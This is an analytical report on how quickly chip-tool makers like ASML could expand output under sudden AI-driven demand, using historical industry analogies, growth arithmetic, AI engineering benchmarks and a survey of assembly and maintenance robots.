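No toolmaker has faced takeoff demand, but makers of other complicated machines have faced sudden surges in orders. Their growth rates are most informative about chip tools when their products share the features that slow expansion in toolmaking: precise parts, a long supply chain, strict qualification, few makers and low volume.

The table scores four industries from 0 to 2 on each feature. The scores are rough judgements, and an EUV scanner would get 2 in every column.

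| Industry | Precision | Long supply chain | Strict qualification | Few makers | Low volume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| LEAP jet engines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| American machine tools, 1939–42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Chinese solar-cell equipment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The gas turbine is the product most similar to semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Wartime machine tools are the closest match in other ways, because they are tools that make tools and buyers wanted every one they could get.

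### American machine tools, 1939–42

Machine tools such as lathes, grinders and milling machines cut the metal parts of other machines, including other machine tools. American arms factories could not open without them. The tools were also slow to build, which a 1950s U.S. Congress report attributed to the "extreme precision and painstaking care" involved.

The industry was small before the war. *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a republished 1941 text, puts its 1938 output at $145 million. Most of the later numbers come from two wartime TIME articles, *Manufacturing* and *Tooling up for 44-54?*, whose figures for 1941 differ slightly.

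| Year | Output | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | $145m | – |
| 1939 | $200m | 38% |
| 1940 | $450m | 125% |
| 1941 | $775–840m | 72–87% |
| 1942 (estimate) | about $1.3bn | about 60% |

Output grew about 6.5-fold in three years, or 87% a year, doubling about every 13 months. Little of this growth was recovery from a slump, since output in 1939 was about a third above what the trade association considered normal.

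The estimate for 1942 rests on two monthly rates. Toolmakers were delivering $100 million of machines a month in December 1941. A year later, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age article *Machine Tools* (1942), they had over $1 billion of unfilled orders and needed nine months to fill them, which implies a little over $110 million a month. (The article's claim that output was fifteen times the 1939 level does not fit these figures.) Growth therefore slowed sharply during 1942, despite the backlog and the War Production Board's request for $166 million a month. After two and a half years of very fast growth, the industry seems to have run into limits that more orders could not remove.

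Hiring accounts for much of the increase. Employment rose from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, or 60% a year, nearly twice as fast as ASML's hiring in 2022. Deliveries per worker also rose by about 64%. Some of that will have come from longer hours and higher prices, and some from subcontracting, because subcontractors' employees do not appear on the toolmakers' payrolls. Makers of printing presses and hoists switched to building machine tools, and thousands of people in other plants made parts or complete machines under contract.

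Parts suppliers had to grow as well. *Earnings in the Manufacture of Industrial Machinery, 1942*, a government wage survey (Brown and Clark, 1943), reports that makers of machine-tool accessories tripled their staff after 1939 and almost quadrupled the total hours worked. Each employee was therefore working up to a third longer.

TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reports that most toolmakers at first resisted pressure to expand and wanted to ration their customers instead. Their sales still more than doubled in 1940. If they had started expanding in earnest in 1939, American arms factories might have had their tools several months earlier.

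Chip toolmakers could copy some of this. A company that machines aircraft parts could probably learn to make frames and vacuum chambers for etchers after some months of qualification. But no large group of companies could switch to making EUV mirrors the way printing-press makers switched to lathes. The United States could also get more machine tools to its arms makers by exporting less, an option the world's fabs as a whole don't have. Exports took close to half of American machine-tool output early in the surge, by TIME's estimate, compared with 20 to 25% normally.

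### The LEAP jet engine

CFM International, a joint venture of GE and France's Safran, makes the LEAP engine for the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX. LEAP deliveries rose from 459 in 2017 to 1,118 in 2018, as FlightGlobal reported, and to 1,736 in 2019. They grew by an average of 94% a year, faster than wartime machine tool output did.

Most of that growth came from replacing an older engine, the CFM56.

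| Year | LEAP | CFM56 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 459 | 1,444 | 1,903 |
| 2018 | 1,118 | 1,044 | 2,162 |
| 2019 | 1,736 | 391 | 2,127 |

Combined deliveries of the two engines grew by less than 6% a year, and Safran (2020) described them as stable. CFM had to teach its workers and suppliers to build a new engine, but it could move people and floor space over from the old one. ASML gets a similar benefit when it replaces the NXE:3600D with faster scanners, but it would not if it had to double the number of scanners it makes.

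Even this changeover caused delays. In spring 2018 LEAP production fell five weeks behind schedule, and for months Airbus and Boeing had aircraft parked outside their factories, finished except for their engines, according to AirInsight.

Early in 2019, CFM expected to make more than 2,000 LEAP engines a year by 2020, according to Info Aéro Québec's *Orders valued at more than $48 billion U.S. at list price*. Then the pandemic removed much of the demand. When demand returned, suppliers of castings and forgings could not keep up. Turbine blades also wore out early in hot, dusty places, so engines in service needed more of the parts that CFM wanted for new ones. CFM delivered 1,407 LEAPs in 2024 and 1,802 in 2025, according to Safran (2026). The 2025 figure was a record, but only 4% above 2019.

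Aircraft engine output recovered when the supply of parts did. Air Data News' *GE Aerospace delivers 2,386 commercial engines in 2025 despite supply chain constraints* reports that GE credited its suppliers, which delivered over 40% more material in 2025 than the year before. LEAP engine deliveries rose by 28%, and some of the remaining material went into spare parts. In *CFM’s Supply Chain Improves, Enabling Fast Leap Production Ramp-Up*, Dubois took CFM's plans for 2026 as a sign that its long period of supply trouble was over.

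CFM delivered 1,565 LEAP engines in the first nine months of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Safran annonce un nouveau bond de son chiffre d'affaires au 3e trimestre* (2026). Growth in the third quarter was only 5%. If fourth-quarter deliveries match the third quarter's, CFM will deliver 2,100 engines this year and reach its 2020 target six years late.

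CFM's 28% growth in 2025 is close to the 30% that ASML plans for 2027. Both companies had more orders than they could fill and depended on a few very specialised suppliers. But CFM had nearly reached its 2025 output six years earlier, so its growth was partly a recovery, and 28% is probably somewhat high for new capacity.

### Gas turbines

Gas turbine makers are expanding to supply power for data centres, but they remember the slump that followed their last expansion. Industrial Info Resources' *The Status of U.S. Combustion Turbine Generation* (2004) describes an American construction boom that peaked in 2002, when power companies added over 400 turbines. In July that year, GE (2002) announced about 2,500 job cuts because it expected American orders and shipments to fall by at least 80% within two years. Its worldwide sales of large turbines fell from 323 in 2002 to 175 in 2003 and 122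 in 2004, according to its 2004 annual report.

A second slump followed in the 2010s. GE shipped 102 gas turbines in 2017 and announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, according to Turbomachinery International's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*.

Demand for gas turbines is now back near its old peak. Worldwide orders passed 100 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, the second-highest total on record (Luckow, 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*). GE Vernova, which took over GE's turbine business, had 116 GW under contract in July, including reservations (GE Vernova, 2026). That is almost six years of production at the 20 GW a year it expected to reach in the third quarter.

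Its expansion plans are modest by comparison.

| GE Vernova | Yearly output | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 20 GW | – |
| 2028 | 24 GW | about 10% a year |
| 2030 | 30 GW | about 12% a year |

The first step was faster and cost little. Wood Mackenzie reports that GE Vernova is spending just over $160 million to go from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026, an increase of 40 to 60%. The company presumably had plenty of spare factory capacity, since its predecessor once sold 323 turbines a year, although today's are larger. ASML's jump in 2026 also came partly from existing capacity.

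Other turbine makers are growing at a similar pace. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts that the world's capacity will rise by 35 GW, reaching 102 GW in 2030, or about 11% a year if that takes four years. Luckow expects only about 30% in total, or 7% a year. Siemens Energy already runs important plants around the clock. Since 2025, it has added capacity for about 30 more medium-sized turbines a year and plans another 15, but customers still wait about three years, according to EUCI.

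BloombergNEF says turbine makers could run short of skilled labour and of parts and materials such as single-crystal blades, forgings and special alloys. Final assembly is less of a difficulty. Makers of smaller turbines also compete with the aerospace industry for some parts, so growth in jet engine production can slow growth in turbine production. Chip toolmakers that share suppliers with other industries would have the same problem.

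It is hard to say how much of the slow growth comes from such shortages and how much from caution. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 GW of turbines a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). If that forecast is right, the industry's capacity will still be 7 to 15% too small in 2030. GE Vernova returned $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of 2026, so it could afford to expand more. But it has been through two busts and will take seriously BloombergNEF's warning that weaker AI demand or cheaper batteries could leave plants underused again.

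Under takeoff demand, turbine makers would surely plan to grow by more than 11% a year. Their current plans are better evidence of how a concentrated industry behaves after a bust than of how fast it could grow.

### Solar-cell equipment

Chinese makers of solar-cell equipment expanded very quickly in the early 2020s, as Chinese companies built most of the world's new solar factories. Solar-cell machines are simpler than chip tools. Making a solar cell takes far fewer steps than making a chip, and a slightly faulty cell still produces electricity, so customers can accept a new supplier after much less testing.

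The industry also had many rivals, and any company that delayed would permanently lose sales to the others. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) mentions solar as an industry in which Chinese manufacturers accepted low margins and invested aggressively.

As a result, by 2024 solar factories could make far more panels than the world was installing, and orders for new equipment fell. If factories can make twice as many panels as buyers want and demand grows by 20% a year, demand takes almost four years to catch up. During that time, equipment makers can sell only replacements and machines for new cell designs.

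Solar equipment is a fair comparison for simpler chip tools such as cleaning machines, which several Chinese companies make, but a poor one for EUV scanners, because ASML has no rival to force it to expand capacity early.

### Epoch AI's study of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. To find a general rule, they compared how fast output of several products grew before and after sudden jumps in demand.

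A yearly multiplier of 1.25 means output grows by 25% a year. The last column is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
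| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small video-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, a range that excludes the highest and lowest values in the table, rubber and drones. They add that the faster growth can last for years if the demand does, and that it is unclear whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production.

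The rule implies that a toolmaker whose output was growing 1.3-fold a year before a takeoff would see it grow 1.8 to 2.9-fold a year afterwards, doubling every 8 to 14 months. ASML, starting from 65 low-NA scanners a year, would reach 392 in the third year at the lower rate and about 1,520 at the higher one. Building 1,520 scanners a year would take about 440 assembly slots even at a cycle time of 15 weeks, compared with 32 slots for the 110 scanners ASML has in mind for 2028.

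ASML's planned 30% growth already responds to a surge in demand for AI chips, so multiplying that growth factor of 1.3 by 1.4 to 2.2 partly counts the same surge twice. Before the surge, ASML's low-NA output grew by 5% a year. Starting from that rate, the rule gives growth of 47 to 131% a year, and ASML would make between 206 and 801 scanners in the third year. The present boom has so far produced a much smaller acceleration. Going from 5% growth to the 30% planned for 2027 multiplies the growth factor by 1.24, close to the figure for drones.

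The acceleration for wartime machine tools also depends on the baseline. Output grew by 38% in 1939 and then by 87% a year, an acceleration of 1.4. If output would have stayed level without the war, the acceleration was 1.9. A rule that depends so heavily on which quiet year is the baseline is hard to apply to toolmakers, because their sales are so uneven.

The wartime products also differ from chip tools. Artillery shells are much simpler than scanners. Fighter aircraft were complicated for their time, but several companies knew how to build them. Car makers converted whole factories to build tanks and aircraft, and governments could order them to do so and decide who got steel and workers. A government in a takeoff might claim similar powers, but no single government controls ASML's whole supply chain.

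There is probably some selection too, because such comparisons draw on the industries people remember, which are those that expanded dramatically in wartime. If gas turbine output was level before the data-centre boom and now grows by 11% a year, the acceleration is only 1.1, well below the range. Turbine makers have not had wartime demand, so this figure is too low for a takeoff, but it comes from a product much more like a scanner.

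But demand in a takeoff could be larger than in any of these cases, a point Denain and Rivière make about robots. Manufacturers would then have a stronger reason to solve every shortage quickly.

The 87% annual growth that machine-tool makers achieved seems a reasonable upper limit for etchers and deposition tools for a few years, given many capable subcontractors and very strong demand. It is roughly twice the growth rate of China's leading toolmakers. That rate is hard to defend for EUV scanners, because Zeiss has no equivalent of the printing-press makers to help it.

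### How soon faster growth could start

Denain and Rivière argue that output cannot rise far above its earlier trend until new factories open. They expect a robot factory in China to take six to nine months at the fastest, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Their best example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which began trial production eight months after groundbreaking.

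In the West, converting an existing car plant can be faster than building a new one. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a very large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars. An old car plant could house some module assembly, but a toolmaker would still have to add cleanrooms and often stiffer floors.

Chinese building speeds would help a scanner factory less than they help a car factory. In the earlier urgent schedule, the first qualified machine came after 23 months. If land and permits took three months and construction took nine, the factory would be ready after 12 months, at the same time as its power connection, test equipment and staff. Assembly and qualification would take another six months, so the first machine would come after 18 months, only five months sooner.

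This delay would substantially reduce output during a short takeoff. If ASML's output grows by 30% in each of the first two years and reaches the annual growth of 1.8 to 2.9-fold only in the third, it would make 200 to 314 low-NA scanners that year. With the faster growth from the start, it would make 392 to 1,520 that year.

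## What AI engineering could speed up

Shortening the wait for new factories and production lines would matter a great deal in a takeoff. AI systems could do much of the engineering far faster than people can. But faster thinking doesn't shorten physical steps such as polishing a mirror or running a machine for 1,000 hours to check that it doesn't fail.

### New tools and more of the same tools

AI could help a toolmaker design a new machine or build more of a machine it already sells. The two tasks differ in how much of the time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting.

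| | Work AI could do | Work that waits on physical events |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new tool | Mechanical, optical and electrical design; simulation; control software; choice of experiments | Making prototype parts; polishing the first mirrors; endurance tests; wafer runs; customer trials |
| Building more of an existing tool | Fault diagnosis; scheduling; search for suppliers; design of factories and jigs; training courses | Polishing more mirrors; constructing halls; installing production equipment; stability tests; qualification |

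Designing a new tool involves more work that AI could speed up, but new tools take years to reach production. Almost ten years passed between ASML's deal with Zeiss on High-NA optics and the first production use of the scanners. A takeoff lasting two or three years would depend mainly on existing tools, perhaps with some redesigned parts.

### The value of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of a project's elapsed time go *s* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

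total gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does the work that takes up half of a project's time ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

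| Share speeded up | Gain at 10 times the speed | Gain at 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of the time. Doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

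How much AI engineering could shorten a project depends on office work's share of the elapsed time, not of the working hours. If a thousand engineers spend a year on drawings while builders pour concrete, faster drawings don't bring the opening forward. In the earlier urgent schedule, a new factory produced its first qualified machine after 23 months. If office work held up everything else for four of those months, AI working ten times as fast would cut the total to 19.4 months, making the project about 1.2 times as fast. A new generation of scanner that takes ten years, half of it office work, would still take five and a half years.

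### Shrinking the physical share

Engineers can also shorten the physical work by choosing tests better and running more of them at once. Suppose a toolmaker wants to find which of 64 power levels is the highest a part can withstand from a laser, and each test takes two weeks. Trying every level in turn on one test rig could take 63 tests, or almost two and a half years. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes six tests, or 12 weeks. Extra rigs shorten this further, because three simultaneous tests cut the range to a quarter and seven cut it to an eighth.

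| Test rigs | Rounds | Total time | Tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 weeks | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 weeks | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 weeks | 14 |
| 63 | 1 | 2 weeks | 63 |

No number of rigs gets the total below two weeks, the length of one test. Somebody also has to build the rigs.

If the physical work goes *p* times as fast, the formula becomes

total gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*p* + *f*/*s*)

If AI speeds up half of a project tenfold, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the other half, the physical work, would raise that to 3.3 times, while doubling the AI's speed would raise it only to 1.9. Once AI engineers are much faster than people, a toolmaker should therefore have them work on shortening the physical steps.

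Capable, a San Francisco start-up that Blekhman describes, seems to have done this. It says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules designs drugs. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice.

Simulation can replace some tests. According to *PhysicsBench* (2026), models trained on earlier simulations have sped up aerodynamic and structural analysis by several orders of magnitude, with enough accuracy for engineering. A toolmaker could use such models to screen thousands of designs for frames or cooling channels and build only the best few. The models would help much less with a failure that nobody has seen before, since neither the training data nor the equations include it.

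AI is also getting better at choosing experiments on real equipment. Meyer reports in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist tailored recipes to a particular laboratory-built vapour deposition reactor in minutes. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research compared engineers with algorithms on a simulated chipmaking process. The engineers did better at the start, but the algorithms were cheaper near the target. Having engineers start and algorithms finish halved the cost of reaching the target. The algorithms were given no prior knowledge of the process, so current models, which are trained on a lot of physics, could probably take over some of the engineers' part.

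If AI speeds up ideas but not testing, testing becomes the bottleneck. Blekhman expects this in research generally. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. A toolmaker that added AI engineers but no test rigs would soon have the same problem.

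### How ASML uses AI

In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, for a stake of about 11%. That was almost as much as ASML spent on property, plant and equipment that year. Dassen said in an October interview published by ASML that Mistral's strength in coding was the main attraction, because scanners increasingly depend on software. ASML also wanted to develop products faster.

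The first uses were fairly modest. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists agents that look for software problems, analysis of machine logs to find the causes of faults, and automatic technical documentation. By June, ASML (2026) had run early pilots in which AI identified certain faults more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers. ASML had also used AI to explore over 12,000 designs and to tune the settings of EUV light sources. The tuning reduced trial and error and gave one customer's scanners more power in early tests.

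Faster diagnosis would shorten only part of a repair. Suppose finding the fault takes 30% of the repair time, and AI does it in 30% of the usual time. The whole repair then takes 79% as long, because technicians still have to fetch the part, fit it and recalibrate the machine. If scanners spend 10% of their time under repair, they gain about two percentage points of working time. Across the 405 EUV scanners assumed for the end of 2026, that would add as much capacity as nine new machines, if AI works as well on all faults as on those in the pilots.

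Most of these uses improve scanners or keep them running, but do little to help ASML build more of them. Existing scanners may be where AI can contribute soonest, since a software upgrade can reach hundreds of them without new mirrors or assembly slots. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, said in Reuters' *ASML plots future of chipmaking tools for AI beyond EUV* that engineers would use AI to speed up the machines' control software and their inspection of chips.

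### AI's engineering ability in late 2026

AI models are now very good at well-defined physics problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), experts checked answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong and found that most of the errors were in the questions, reference solutions or grading. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved its score from 47% to 79% on a set of very hard physics questions. On another set of research-level problems, it solved 94% in at least one of four attempts.

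Models are also improving quickly at designing simple hardware. BenchCAD tests whether they can wire circuit boards and rebuild parts and assemblies from drawings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 out of 1, compared with 0.444 for the previous version (Stevenson 2026, *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*). Fable 5.2 has also designed a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, including their circuit boards, cases and software. A lithography scanner has around 100,000 parts and far tighter tolerances, but many of its brackets, covers and cable guides are no harder to design than a speakerphone.

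AI agents still have difficulty with complete professional engineering jobs. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering, each with dozens of project documents. The best agent scored 50.6%, taking about an hour and $17 per task. Many of the tasks involve cabling, cooling and structural design for buildings, so the results are more relevant to new factories than to new scanners. An agent this cheap can produce several designs for an engineer to choose from, but the engineer has to check them all, which is slow for something like a cleanroom cooling system.

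*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the programs engineers use for design, simulation and manufacturing. The best agent scored 44.7 out of 100. Only 3.6% of attempts succeeded when a job required passing files between several programs, as most real projects do. The models tested were older than Fable 5.2, so the latest ones probably do better. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark that includes chip design, hardware design and materials science, the best model scored 12%.

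AI can already help small suppliers too. In Amodo's *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer tested whether models could read engineering drawings and plan how to cut the parts, with mixed results. A company that normally machines aircraft parts would need this kind of planning to start making frames for etchers.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip. In *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published the same month, the company said the models were helping its hardware teams test ideas faster. IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, reports that an employee side project produced drawings for a device in a week and samples in a month. If the month includes the week of drawing, even instant design would have shortened the project by only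 about a quarter.

These scores are a poor guide to the limits of AI in a takeoff, when by assumption it would be much more capable. They are more relevant to the next year or two, when toolmakers choose the parts and lay out the factories for 2028 and 2029.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, the world's chip capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7%. Advanced capacity would grow by 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%.

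Much of the argument concerns yield. No simulation fully captures how the process steps affect one another, and a change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350. AI could analyse the defects almost instantly, but the fab would still have to run wafers for months to produce them. Fabs have historically needed one to two years of this work for each advanced process. The engineer adds that EUV scanners depend on specialised suppliers, and that AI can't speed up concrete curing or long reliability tests.

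The engineer expects better planning to cut three to six months from the 18 to 38 months it takes to build a fab. Saving three months out of 18, or six out of 38, would make construction about 1.2 times as fast. That matches the lower end of the engineer's overall estimate, which is that growth rates would be 20 to 30% higher than before. But the engineer does not derive that estimate from these savings and calls it a guess based on personal experience. The essay gives ASML's output as 65 EUV scanners a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is correct, and the error does not affect the growth estimate.

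A bigger problem is that the 14% baseline is SEMI's forecast from June 2025, before the largest increases in orders. On the earlier figures, the stock of EUV scanners should grow by about 20% a year from 2026 to 2028 without superhuman AI. Advanced wafer capacity will probably grow more slowly, because newer chips need more EUV layers. But ordinary demand may have raised capacity growth by as much as the engineer expects from AI. If the baseline is now 18%, the same proportional gain from AI would raise it to 22 to 23%.

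The engineer names several developments that would show the estimate to be too low. The most relevant is ASML raising its output from about 65 EUV scanners a year to 200 or more within two years, which would take growth of 75% a year. This is a very demanding test, since growth of 50% a year would already make 17 to 18% look much too low.

### What superhuman engineers might redesign

The Samsung engineer mostly imagines AI doing today's office jobs faster. More optimistic people expect it to change what the factory has to do. Paul Eremenko, a former Airbus technology chief, co-founded P-1 AI to build what it calls engineering AGI, which would design things humans cannot. Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres* describes a plan to start with data centre cooling systems and work up to aircraft and starships. Sequoia is an investor promoting the idea, and P-1 AI's first products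 are far simpler than a scanner.

Still, better engineering could plausibly raise output without new buildings. Opticians correct a precision mirror by measuring it, polishing away the errors and measuring again. Suppose a mirror needs 20 rounds, and an AI cuts that to ten by better predicting the effect of each one. If polishing limits output, the same machines can then finish twice as many mirrors. AI could also write software that compensates for small errors in a part, so more suppliers can make it, or replace a scarce component with one that several companies already sell.

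AI engineers could also work throughout the supply chain at once. TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) reports that EUV scanners depend on about 200 main suppliers and roughly 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain. Most of these companies could never hire dozens of first-rate engineers. At the hourly cost of the best agent in PLE, running ten agents around the clock at each of the 2,000 companies would cost about $2.9 billion a year. ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was almost twice that.

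Some of the knowledge needed to build chipmaking tools is not written down. Zeiss's small team that builds measuring machines, for example, will have learned things about alignment and vibration that aren't in any manual. Engineers would have to record what they know, or let AI watch them work, before that knowledge could spread to other companies.

A redesigned part also has to pass the usual tests. Suppose designing one takes ten months, making the first batch takes three, and qualification takes seven. AI that designs ten times as fast would cut the total from 20 months to 11, making the whole process about 1.8 times as fast. If the supplier and the toolmaker also overlap their tests and finish in four months, the total falls to eight months, 2.5 times as fast as the original. But neither change would help much with a seal or coating that has to last a year.

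### From faster projects to faster growth

Shorter projects raise the growth rate because each expansion can start sooner. If ASML and all its suppliers now need a year to add 30%, and AI lets them do it in half the time, output grows by 1.3 × 1.3, or 69% a year. More generally,

yearly growth factor = 1.3^(total gain)

| Gain in speed | Growth a year | Low-NA scanners in the second year, from 65 |
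|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 110 |
| 1.2 (office work is a small share) | 37% | 122 |
| 1.8 (office work is half) | 60% | 167 |
| 3.3 (physical work also takes half the time) | 138% | 367 |

Reaching 200 scanners in the second year would require every step of expansion to go about 2.1 times as fast. If half of the elapsed time is physical, AI that speeds up only office work can at most double the pace, so it would also have to shorten the polishing, testing and building. The Samsung engineer and the optimists therefore disagree largely about how much of that physical time better engineering can remove.

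The table's timing is optimistic. ASML has already ordered many of the parts for its next year of output, so AI engineers cannot change that year's output much. If output grows by 30% in the first year, it has to grow by 137% in the second to reach 200. ASML would probably miss that target even if AI later turned out to be extremely useful.

After the first year, AI engineering alone could plausibly produce growth of 37 to 60% for EUV scanners. The upper figure requires AI to speed up the slowest supplier as much as all the others, and that supplier may well be an optics plant where physical processes take most of the time. Makers of etchers and deposition tools could gain more, because many more companies could learn to make the parts for those tools.

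## Robots in tool assembly

If ASML grows by 30% a year, it needs about 20% more assembly labour each year, even after allowing for workers getting faster with experience. Robots could supply some of that labour without years of training, but in late 2026 they can do only the simplest parts of the job.

### What technicians do by hand

Omroep Brabant's *Hier wordt het goud van ASML gebouwd* (2026) describes a reporter's visit to ASML's cleanroom in Veldhoven, a hall the size of several football pitches where over 2,500 people work, with staff present day and night. Self-driving carts carry the parts, and mechanics click them into place and connect large numbers of cables. One mechanic said it took just over a week to put together the machine he was working on, which was the size of a removal van.

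| Task | What technicians do | Main difficulty for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Placing modules | Guide a heavy section into position as a crane lowers it | A small bump can damage nearby parts |
| Cables and hoses | Thread them through narrow gaps and plug them in | They bend unpredictably, and the sockets are often out of sight |
| Vacuum joints | Fit a seal, tighten a ring of bolts evenly, then test for leaks | A hair or scratch on the seal can cause a leak |
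| Aligning optics | Measure the error, adjust, let the part settle and measure again | Tiny movements and changes in temperature matter |
| Cleaning and inspection | Wipe surfaces and look for particles or damage | Faults vary and can be hard to see |

Conventional robots repeat programmed movements, and toolmakers build too few machines to justify the programming time. If programming a robot to make one joint takes 500 hours and saves one hour per machine, a factory that builds 1,000 cars a day recovers the time in half a day. ASML, at 65 low-NA scanners a year, would need almost eight years. By then it would probably have changed the design, since it is about to drop the NXE:3600D and introduce the 3800F. With a general-purpose robot that could learn the same job in ten hours, ASML would recover the time in eight weeks.

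Cleanliness is a reason both for and against robots. People shed skin flakes, so clean air flows constantly from ceiling to floor in the Veldhoven hall. Workers who leave to use the toilet have to put on fresh cleanroom clothing afterwards. Builders of particle accelerators, who also have to control dust, have begun to automate the cleaning and joining of vacuum parts. But a robot's motors and sliding cables also shed particles, and its grease can give off vapours that settle on mirrors. An ordinary warehouse robot would need sealed joints and different lubricants before it could work near EUV optics.

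Machines already do much of the most precise work at parts suppliers. In computer-controlled polishing, an instrument maps the errors in a mirror's surface, and a computer calculates how long a polishing tool or a beam of ions should stay over each spot:

time at a spot = height to remove / removal rate

A computer-controlled beam that removes a tenth of a nanometre per second takes 20 seconds to correct a spot that is two nanometres too high. Computer-controlled milling machines cut metal frames and vacuum chambers directly from a digital design. People still clamp the workpieces, remove sharp edges, wash the parts and carry them to measuring instruments. Robots that took over these jobs could keep the machines running at night, but they would not make the parts more accurate.

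### Maintenance robots

Toolmakers have started with robots that service tools in their customers' fabs. Lam's robot Dextro, introduced in December 2024, works on Lam's machines at several fabs around the world, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. Notebookcheck reports that Dextro installs replaceable parts more than twice as accurately as people, which improves etching near the edge of the wafer. It also tightens the bolts on vacuum seals to an exact specification, a job that technicians get wrong about 5% of the time.

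A technician building a new etcher does much the same work as one servicing an installed etcher, but repeats it less often. Notebookcheck puts Dextro's workload at 50 to 100 process chambers a month, or 600 to 1,200 services a year. That is enough repetition to justify teaching a robot each movement, whereas a toolmaker may build only a few dozen of a particular model.

Tokyo Electron uses Nvidia software to train maintenance robots on digital twins, which are detailed simulations made from its own designs. Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron, Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI, robotics* (2026) explains that simulation speeds up training because the robots have to work on many different tool configurations. The same method would suit assembly, because a toolmaker has complete drawings of every machine before it builds the first one. Simulations are less reliable for cables and soft seals,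 whose behaviour depends on friction and small differences between parts.

Chipmakers are at an earlier stage. In *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, Wang (2026) reported in September that Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its fabs and will probably begin with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, describes work by the three rivals on a common charging standard for mobile robots.

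Rules for maintenance robots are also recent. In December 2025, one SEMI committee set up a task force on how such robots communicate, according to SEMI's *Japan I&C Committee Minutes* (2025). Another committee started one, led by two Tokyo Electron employees, on the safety of mobile maintenance robots (SEMI's *EHS Japan TC Chapter Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

Maintenance robots could help toolmakers expand, even if they aren't used in assembly, by freeing field engineers to install new tools. The engineers who install tools at a fab often have the same skills as those who service old ones. If a toolmaker has 1,000 field engineers who spend 60% of their time on maintenance, and robots take over a quarter of that work, the company gains the equivalent of 150 engineers for installations. These engineers already know the machines, so they need far less training than recruits.

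### General-purpose robots in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a test on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik succeeded 96% of the time at moving loose metal brackets from bins to containers, ready for assembly.

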